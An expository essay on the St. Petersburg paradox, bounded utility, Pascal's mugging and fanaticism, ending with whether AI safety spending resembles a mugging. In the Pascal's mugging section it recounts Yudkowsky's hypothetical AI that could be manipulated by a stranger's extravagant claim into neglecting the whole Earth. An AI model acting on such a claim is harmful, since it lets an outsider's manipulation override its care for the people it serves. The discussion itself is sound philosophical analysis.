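The logarithmic player stops short of paying 100 per cent of their wealth because logarithmic utility falls steeply near zero, towards minus infinity. This has nothing to do with whether utility has a ceiling. Cramer's square root has no ceiling either, but it gives zero wealth a utility of zero. Someone who applies it to their total wealth would give up everything they own for a game that pays nothing on the first toss and 4^n ducats on any later toss n.

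The growth-rate argument for the logarithm does not help here either. It assumes that gambles are repeated, and Peters accepted that this assumption fails for Menger's game, which he called "a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity".

### Savage's axioms

Menger's argument depends on the judgement that the price is too high. The economist Paul Samuelson, who admired the paper, complained that it often appealed to what "sane" or "normal" people would do. In *Infinite Prospects*, the philosophers Russell and Isaacs (2020) also distrust such judgements, because people are bad at responding to large numbers. In one experiment they cite, people offered no more to save 20,000 birds than others offered to save 2,000. A better argument for a ceiling would start from rules for consistent choice and not mention the price.

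The statistician Leonard Savage published a set of such rules in 1954. Anyone who obeys them chooses as if maximising expected utility, with probabilities and utilities that can be worked out from their choices. Wakker (1993) recounts in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* that Savage and the mathematician Peter Fishburn later discovered that the rules also imply bounded utility, which Savage had not foreseen. Arrow found the same for a similar system.

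The proof uses a St. Petersburg game. Suppose a woman obeys Savage's axioms but her utility has no ceiling. Then there is a gamble, f, whose prize for toss n has a utility of at least 2^n, and she prefers f to every sure outcome. Let g be the same gamble with a better prize for the first toss. She prefers g to every sure outcome as well. Under one of Savage's axioms, if she prefers one gamble to every possible outcome of another, she cannot strictly prefer the other. She prefers f to every outcome of g and g to every outcome of f, so the two must be equally good to her. But g gives a better prize than f if the first toss lands heads and the same prize otherwise, so under another axiom she must strictly prefer g. This is a contradiction, so her utility must have a ceiling.

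A similar argument about losses shows that utility must also have a floor. The logarithm has neither a floor nor a ceiling, so the infinite loss on which Peters relied is as much a violation as the infinite gain.

How much this proves depends on why one accepts the axioms. Arrow wrote that rational utility should be bounded because "such an assumption is needed to avoid" the paradox, but this will not persuade anyone who doubts that a ceiling is the right way to avoid it. Savage had not set out to prove anything about ceilings, so his result is less circular, but it may also suggest that one of his axioms is too strong.

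The Stanford entry traces the ceiling to an axiom called continuity. If B lies between A and C in a person's preferences, then some gamble between A and C must be exactly as good as B. This rules out any option with infinite value. Someone who values every dollar equally has no ceiling on her utility, but she still satisfies the axiom as long as she compares only gambles with finitely many prizes. Her preferences conflict with it when they must also cover gambles with infinitely many prizes.

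### Lin and the two tickets

Russell and Isaacs describe a woman called Lin who values every dollar equally, however many she has. She owns a ticket, ticket A, for a St. Petersburg game that pays $2, $4, $8 and so on. She values the ticket above every finite sum, for the reason Hájek and Nover gave.

A stranger in another town offers to trade his ticket B for Lin's ticket. Ticket B is for an identical game with a different coin. The stranger will add $100 because ticket B has bad associations for him. The taxi there and back costs $50, so Lin would end up $50 ahead with an equally good ticket, and she sets off.

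On the doorstep she learns that the stranger's coin first came up heads on the fourth toss, so ticket B is worth $16 and the swap would give her $116. She still values ticket A above any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer than if she had never left.

Any other result would have led to the same decision, because every possible prize is finite. Lin could have known before calling the taxi that she would refuse the swap when she arrived. She preferred going and swapping to staying at home, but following her preferences at each step was certain to leave her worse off than staying at home.

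She still loses money if she plans ahead. Suppose the stranger is coming to her house and will tell her how her ticket has done before offering her a fresh one, this time in exchange for her ticket and $100. She knows that once she hears her result, whatever it is, she will accept. At the moment she thinks that a bad deal, so she would pay $50 to stop him from coming. But she could have let him come, kept her ticket and saved the $50.

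Russell and Isaacs trace the problem to a rule they call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. The rule applies when the possibilities are divided into a finite or countably infinite list of events, exactly one of which will happen and each of which has a positive probability. If option B is at least as good as option A given each event, then B is at least as good as A overall. If B is also strictly better given at least one of the events, it is strictly better overall. Savage's sure-thing principle is the same rule for finite lists.

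Lin breaks the rule whichever ticket she prefers. She prefers either ticket, unplayed, to any particular result of the other, so the rule would require her to prefer each ticket to the other.

Lin avoids the trap if her utility has a ceiling. The expected utility of a ticket is then a finite average of the utilities of its prizes, so some prizes are better than an unplayed ticket. If ticket B had won one of those prizes, she would make the swap, so the trip would no longer be certain to fail. A logarithmic player also avoids the trap with ordinary tickets, because those have a finite price, but not with two tickets for Menger's game.

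Some philosophers deny that Lin has done anything irrational. They hold that rationality applies to each choice separately, and that a series of sensible choices may still turn out badly. Others say she should commit to the swap in advance and go through with it whatever she learns. Russell and Isaacs think this gives up on decision theory for all choices but one. They also point out that both replies would undermine a standard argument for Savage's finite principle, which uses the same kind of sure loss. This seems right, and it makes their argument a problem for anyone who defends expected utility by appealing to sure losses. Someone who never accepted such appeals has less reason to worry about Lin.

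The principle rules out an endless series of prospects, each at least twice as good as the one before, but it does not quite require a ceiling in the ordinary sense. Russell and Isaacs imagine Maggie, who can visit the aquarium, visit the park or stay at home. Any chance of the aquarium, however small, matters more to her than any chance of the park. No ordinary number can express how much more she values the aquarium, but she obeys the principle because she ranks nothing above the aquarium. The principle therefore allows infinite value, provided that the series of better and better things ends.

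Russell and Isaacs end their paper unsure whether to accept their own conclusion. They quote the philosopher Vann McGee, who objected that if utility has a ceiling, a person must be willing to give up a thousand years of happiness starting at some future date for a Snickers bar today. They also consider a man who would give up a dollar for any chance above zero of living longer, as long as the chance was of enough extra years. His preference seems reasonable, but it generally requires unbounded utility.

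### Leaving some gambles out

A theory of choice can keep utility unbounded by limiting which gambles it has to rank. *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023) identifies two features of Savage's framework that together force a ceiling on utility: there are infinitely many events, each with positive probability, and a person must have preferences over every way of assigning outcomes to those events.

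Wakker rejects the second requirement and keeps Savage's other axioms. In his version, people must be able to rank every gamble with finitely many outcomes. They may also rank gambles with infinitely many outcomes if the expected utility is finite. The amount that outcomes above a cut-off contribute to expected utility must shrink towards zero as the cut-off rises. Bernoulli's game meets this condition under logarithmic utility, but Menger's does not, because every toss adds a full unit of expected utility.

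This blocks both Savage's proof and the story of the two tickets, since Lin's preferences no longer have to cover her tickets. But she also couldn't conclude from the theory that a ticket whose smallest prize is $2 is better than a dollar, although it obviously is. As with Hájek and Smithson's doubtful bank, the theory would also give her no guidance on any choice that carries even a tiny chance of getting such a ticket. To keep the theory useful, she must either treat that chance as zero or add separate rules for the gambles the theory omits.

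### Ord's infinite values

Another reply accepts that the game has infinite value but distinguishes between infinite values. In ordinary mathematics, half of infinity is still infinity, so a 50% chance of playing the game has the same expected utility as playing it for certain. Many theorists took such results as a reason to put a ceiling on utility. In *Evaluating the Infinite*, the philosopher Ord (2025) instead proposes using hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers of different sizes and follow the usual rules of arithmetic.

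Each hyperreal is represented by an endless sequence of ordinary numbers. The sequence 1, 2, 3, … represents an infinite number called ω, and 2, 4, 6, … represents 2ω. To add up an infinite series, Ord uses the sequence of its running totals.

He applies this to a St. Petersburg game with prizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on in units of utility. He goes through the utility levels 1, 2, 3, … in order and adds up each level multiplied by its probability. Only the prize levels have a positive probability, and each adds one unit, so the running totals are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 and so on. At level N the total is the base-2 logarithm of N, rounded down. The game's value is therefore log₂ ω, rounded down, which is infinite but much smaller than ω. A half chance of playing is now worth half as much as playing for certain.

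The answer depends on the order of the sum. Adding up the game toss by toss gives 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which equals ω. Under Ord's formula, doubling every prize also leaves the game's value two units short of double. Ord recognises that his method handles such changes badly and suggests another way of arranging the sum that might fix this.

Assigning the game a more precise infinite value does not answer Russell and Isaacs's argument. Suppose Lin owns something with exactly the value that Ord assigns to the game. She should be indifferent between keeping it and swapping it for a ticket to the game. But every prize is finite, so she knows she would regret the swap however the coin landed. The same argument applies to any other infinite value, and any finite value would be too low because some shortened version of the game is worth more.

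Ord concedes this. He considers denying that any certain outcome could have an infinite value as small as the game's, which would mean Lin could never own such a thing. He is reluctant because values of that size also arise when he adds up benefits over infinite time or space. The denial would not solve Lin's original problem anyway, which involves only tickets and ordinary sums of money. If an extra $50 makes a ticket better, as Ord would want, she will still take the taxi, refuse the swap and come home $50 poorer.

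Ord's best guess is that the sure-thing principle fails in infinite cases, though he accepts that giving it up has a downside. One argument for a ceiling on utility is that infinite expectations are impossible to compare, and his theory weakens that argument. But under his theory the game is still worth more than any finite sum.

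## Pascal's mugging, fanaticism and spending on AI risk

Menger's game needs an endless list of prizes, but a single prize can cause similar trouble if it is large enough. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation. 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of threes that many layers high, and 3^^^^3 is far larger. The threat is almost certainly empty, but even if its probability were a decimal with as many zeros as the Bible has letters, the expected number of deaths would still be practically 3^^^^3.

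Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, worried about a machine that gives simpler hypotheses higher probabilities. A few symbols can describe an enormous number, so the stakes in a hypothesis can grow much faster than its probability shrinks. Such a machine might neglect the whole Earth because of a claim that a stranger made as a joke.

Pascal's mugging is named after Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of an infinite reward in heaven outweighs every earthly sacrifice. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, reworked the argument with finite rewards and Pascal as the victim. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers to repay the contents of Pascal's wallet 2,000 times over. Pascal refuses, because he thinks larger promises are less likely to be kept. The mugger then claims magical powers and asks how likely he is to keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in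 10 quadrillion. His wallet is worth one happy day to him, so the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal hands over the wallet because he expects to gain 100 happy days on average in exchange for one.

Pascal's mistake may be to give the same probability to every promise, whatever its size. If he lowered the probability at least as fast as the promised prize grew, the mugger could never name a large enough prize. But Pascal would need a reason to think the probability falls that fast, and Yudkowsky's point about short descriptions suggests it might not. Pascal could also reply that keeping the wallet might bring him an equally vast reward. This reply works only if the two possibilities cancel exactly, because with stakes this large the slightest difference would decide his choice.

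Admitting that people estimate tiny probabilities badly does not help enough either. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a friend raises this worry, and Pascal tests it by supposing that half of all muggers have a 10^−16 chance of being honest and half a 10^−20 chance, and that he cannot tell them apart. He should therefore use the average, about 5 × 10^−17, whatever he guesses. Each mugger offers a prize that would be worth 1.5 happy days in expectation if Pascal's guess were right. If he guesses 10^−16, the offer is really worth 0.75 days and he should refuse. If he guesses 10^−20, the mugger has to promise 10,000 times as much, and the offer is worth 7,500 days. Pascal should therefore turn away the muggers who look more honest and pay the ones who look less so.

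### The price of half a fortune

Suppose a stranger asks someone with wealth W for half of it and promises a prize in return, which he will deliver with probability p. The table gives the smallest prize that would make the offer acceptable under each of three utility functions of final wealth, x.

| Chance of the prize | Linear utility, x | Logarithmic utility, log x | Bounded utility, x/(x + W) |
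|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | W | 1.5 W | 1.5 W |
| 1 in 3 | 1.5 W | 3.5 W | 4.5 W |
| 1 in 10 | 5 W | 511.5 W | no prize is enough |
| 1 in 1,000 | 500 W | about 5 × 10^300 W | no prize is enough |
| 1 in 10^10 | 5 × 10^9 W | about 2^(10^10) W | no prize is enough |

With linear utility, the prize only has to be large enough to offset the odds. With logarithmic utility, giving up half of W loses as much utility as doubling one's wealth gains. At odds of one in ten billion, winning must therefore double the half the player kept about ten billion times, which takes a prize with about three billion digits. The mugger has to promise far more under logarithmic utility, but he can still name a number that large.

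The bounded function has a ceiling of 1. Someone with wealth W starts with a utility of 1/2, and staking half their wealth lowers it to 1/3, a loss of 1/6. Winning can then add at most 2/3, so the bet is worth taking only if the chance of winning is above one in four. This person would refuse the bet at exactly one in four, even if the prize were the entire world economy.

A different utility curve would make the player less cautious. Suppose utility is x/(x + K), where K is the wealth at which it reaches half its ceiling. The player then refuses every offer with odds of W/(2(W + K)) or worse. If K is 1,000 W, the cut-off is about 1 in 2,000. If K is 5 × 10^9 W, the cut-off is just below 1 in 10^10, and the player will pay the mugger if the promised prize is large enough. No choice of K makes the player refuse the mugger but accept an honest bet with the same stake, odds and prize.

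Bernoulli had a good reason to give money diminishing marginal utility. A rich person has already met their most urgent needs, so another ducat does less for them. This reasoning doesn't apply to the number of lives saved, because the millionth person rescued has as much to lose as the first and matters just as much. Bostrom's mugger offers Pascal happy days for a similar reason, because Pascal has said that 2,000 happy days are twice as good as 1,000.

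One could still use a concave utility function out of aversion to risk, and hold that rescuing ten people for certain is better than an even chance of rescuing nine or eleven. But moderate risk aversion doesn't put an upper limit on utility, since logarithmic utility implies risk aversion at every level and still grows without limit.

### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that the choice between accepting and refusing such long shots does not depend on expected utility. In their example, a dying woman holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap looks like an excellent deal. She dies that night after 50,000 swaps, holding a ticket for 10^50,000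 years that had less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working.

Any theory that compares such gambles has to do at least one of three things:

- **Fanaticism.** For any sure good and any probability above zero, some finite prize is large enough to make the gamble better. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness.
- **Timidity.** Someone may at some point pass up an arbitrarily large increase in the prize to avoid a tiny fall in its probability.
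- **Intransitivity.** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The proof follows the devil's method. If a theory is not timid, a large enough prize can always justify another small drop in probability. Enough of these drops will take the probability from certainty to any level above zero. If "better than" is transitive, the last gamble must be better than the sure thing, so the theory is fanatical.

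The three kinds of utility function lead to different choices here too. A woman who values every year equally takes all 50,000 swaps. If her utility is log(1 + years), she stops after about 1,000, with a 37 per cent chance of 10^1,000 years. But the devil can persuade her to continue by increasing the number of zeros by one per cent with each swap. With a bounded utility of years/(years + 100), she stops after five, because she prefers a 99.5 per cent chance of 100,000 years to a 99.4 per cent chance of a million. Better offers won't persuade her to continue, since her utility is already close to its upper limit.

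That last refusal may be reasonable for one person's lifespan, but it is harder to defend when the prize is other people's lives. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, points out that with a ceiling, there is some large number of people such that saving them for certain is better than an almost certain chance of saving any larger number. She also compares two options that depend on a coin toss. Option A creates a great many happy lives on heads and gives one person a headache on tails. Option B creates vastly more happy lives on heads and gives two people headaches on tails. If the value of the lives in option A is close enough to the ceiling, the second headache outweighs all the extra lives in option B.

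Kosonen's most general objection is that a theory violates Ex Ante Pareto if it adds up everyone's well-being and then puts a ceiling on the total. Ex Ante Pareto is the principle that a gamble is better overall if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. Suppose a distant population is equally likely to be huge or small, and Ann can have either two extra happy years if it is huge or one if it is small. The first gamble is better for her and makes no difference to anyone else. But the theory recommends the second, because if the population is huge, total utility is already near the ceiling and her two years add almost nothing to it.

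### Arguments for fanaticism

Few people find fanaticism attractive. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) illustrates it with a donor who has $2,000. The donor can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives. A fanatic would fund it even if that chance were 1 in 10^100.

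Wilkinson doubts that we can trust our dislike of this result. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. People who treat those chances alike are poor judges of a 1 in 10^100 chance. This weakens the intuition against fanaticism, but it gives no reason to accept fanaticism.

Beckstead and Thomas imagine that n people may exist in a galaxy nobody here can affect, and that we can choose between two ways of creating more people here.

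| | Event E (1 in 10) | Event F (1 in 10 trillion) | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the distant galaxy | n | 0 | 0 |
| Option 1 adds | a trillion × n | 0 | 0 |
| Option 2 adds | 0 | n | 0 |

Option 1 has a trillion times the chance of creating a trillion times as many people, so it is surely better. But if we also count people in the distant galaxy, option 2 is very slightly more likely to give n people than option 1 is to give vastly more. For some numbers like these, a timid theory must deny that option 1 is better, which would make our decision depend on people we cannot affect.

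The principle behind this argument is that adding the same distant events to two options never changes which is better. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, shows that this principle cannot hold for every gamble. Let S be a St. Petersburg game that creates 2, 4, 8 and so on happy lives. Let X and Y be games with the same odds as S that create 1, 3, 7 and so on, one life fewer for each outcome. S is clearly better than either. Suppose an extra coin links the games. On heads, X creates one life and Y creates twice as many as S, minus one. On tails, X and Y swap roles. X and Y each keep their original odds, but together they always create exactly twice as many lives as S. By the principle, two copies of S should be better than X and Y together, yet the totals are identical.

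A fanatic can restrict the principle to gambles with finitely many outcomes, and Russell shows that restricted versions still support fanaticism. The restriction is not arbitrary, since infinite games cause problems for many otherwise sensible rules. But the fanatic is then defending a principle with an exception, as a defender of ceilings also does.

Wilkinson's final argument runs into a similar problem. He adds the same uncertainty about distant events to a long shot and to a safe option. If that uncertainty has the right shape, the long shot is at least as likely as the safe option to reach any given level of total value, so everyone should prefer it. Yet someone who rejects fanaticism, and who ignores distant events once they know about them, would prefer the safe option whatever they learned. It seems irrational to choose against a preference one is certain to have after learning more.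 But fanatics do this too, which is how Lin lost her taxi fare in Russell and Isaacs's story of the two tickets.

### Is AI safety work a mugging?

The dispute affects how we should spend money now. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that the best options today are those with the best effects on the far future. They note that recorded history covers 5,000 years, and that humanity has more than 200,000 years left if it lasts as long as a typical mammal species. The Earth could stay habitable for a billion years.

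One way to affect that future is to reduce the chance that advanced AI destroys it. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper gives the example of spending $1 billion on aligning superintelligent AI (making it pursue the goals people intend) for a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. The same money could help many people now with near certainty. Greaves and MacAskill consider fanaticism one of the most pressing objections to their view, and they reply in part that rejecting fanaticism also has implausible consequences.

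Wilkinson cites a 2019 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that bednets prevent the death of a young child for about $3,710. At that price, $1 billion would prevent about 270,000 deaths. A 1 in 100,000 chance of saving all eight billion people alive today saves 80,000 lives in expectation, so bednets do more good if only present people count. The AI spending does more good if the catastrophe would deprive more than 27 billion people of their lives, including people not yet born. The people alive today plus about 150 years of births, at 130 million a year, would reach that number. The argument therefore depends on counting future people, but far fewer than 3^^^^3 of them.

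The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in April 2026 that whether AI safety work is a Pascal's mugging depends on how likely the work is to make a difference. He was disputing the common reply that it can't be a mugging because the chance of an AI catastrophe is high. Suppose God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell. A stranger in an alley says he can make it land the right way in return for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50 per cent, but this is still a mugging, because the chance that handing over your wallet makes any difference is minute.

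Thornley nonetheless thinks AI safety work passes the right test. The outcome is still open, and most people are only about four acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company. A person's chance of making a difference is therefore plausibly far above the mugger's one in 10 quadrillion, though these facts don't provide an estimate of it. Work on AI might also make a catastrophe more likely, so the relevant figure is the chance of preventing one minus the chance of causing one.

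The relevant probability also depends on who is deciding. A government may be able to reduce the risk substantially even if no single citizen can, so for a government, a high risk of catastrophe is a good answer to the charge. Small contributions can also add up. If 10,000 people each reduce the risk by one in a million, together they reduce it by one percentage point, so it would be odd to call each person's work pointless.

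Pascal's mugging doesn't work this way. The mugger either has magic powers or he doesn't, and 10,000 people paying him doesn't make it more likely that he does. AI safety work falls between these cases. Some efforts succeed where others fail, but if the whole approach is mistaken, they all fail.

Probabilities of one in a million are also common in ordinary safety work. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flying hours, and an engine failure causes a fatal crash on far fewer than one flight in a million, but pilots still rehearse for engine failure. Astronomers look for asteroids large enough to end civilisation, although the chance of an impact is between one in a million and one in ten million per century.

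So a one-in-a-million chance is no reason by itself to dismiss a project. The comparison helps less in deciding how much to spend, because engineers have records of engine failures but nobody has records of averted AI catastrophes. Russell's Pascal faces a version of this problem when his friend imagines future donors choosing between bednets and "magical machines". The donors may have overestimated a small chance, even though no mugger is raising the promised reward until the calculation favors handing over the money.

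It can be hard to distinguish a Pascal's mugging from a plausible argument about the long-term future. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021), the mugger asks only for a pint of beer and doesn't claim to have magical powers. He relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and on the minute chance that an everyday action affects it.

### When the utility function changes the answer

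*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) shows that a ceiling on utility often doesn't favour spending on bednets over AI safety. In the mugging, the good outcome is almost impossible whatever Pascal does, whereas human survival already has a substantial probability, which the money raises slightly. Even a rule like Buffon's, on which we ignore very unlikely outcomes, gives no reason to ignore a fall in the risk of extinction from 50 per cent to 49.999 per cent, because neither extinction nor survival is very unlikely.

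Tarsney also shows that someone who always prefers a small sure benefit to any shift in probability below, say, one in a million can accept a series of trades that leaves them worse off in every state of the world. If there are a million equally likely states, each worth 1,000,001 points, the first trade might add a point in every state but take 1,000,001 points from the first. The next does the same to the second state, and so on. This person accepts every trade, and after a million of them every state is worth 1,000,000 points, one fewer than at the start.

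To compare the three utility functions on the $1 billion choice, let x be the number of lives. Suppose 100 trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives (100 million births a year for a million years) and none if it doesn't. The nets add 270,000 lives whether or not humanity survives. The last column instead uses a 1 in 10^30 chance of making a difference and a future of 10^52 lives, which Bostrom once estimated for an interstellar civilisation of digital minds.

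| Utility | 1 in 100,000; extinction risk 10% | 1 in 100,000; extinction risk 50% | 1 in 10^30; extinction risk 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: x | AI safety | AI safety | AI safety |
| Logarithmic: log(x + 10 billion) | AI safety | AI safety | bednets |
| Bounded: x/(x + 10 billion) | AI safety | bednets | bednets |

In the last column, linear utility multiplies a tiny chance by a huge number of lives and gets 10^22 expected lives. Logarithmic utility rises by the same amount with each doubling, so a future of 10^52 lives is only about ten times as valuable as one of 100 trillion, far too little to offset the tiny chance. This kind of case resembles a mugging, and Bernoulli's curve does change the answer here.

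At odds of 1 in 100,000, the linear and logarithmic functions give the same ranking of bednets and AI safety. The bounded function's ranking depends on how likely extinction already is. If humanity survives, the world is so close to the ceiling that 270,000 more lives add almost nothing, so nearly all the value of the nets comes from the case where humanity goes extinct. Under this function, the nets are the better choice only if the risk of extinction is above about 37 per cent, so a pessimist about AI should buy bednets and an optimist should pay for AI safety.

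Even that depends on the scale of the curve. If utility reached half its ceiling at 100 billion lives instead of ten billion, AI safety would win at both levels of risk in the first two columns. At one billion, the nets would win at both levels.
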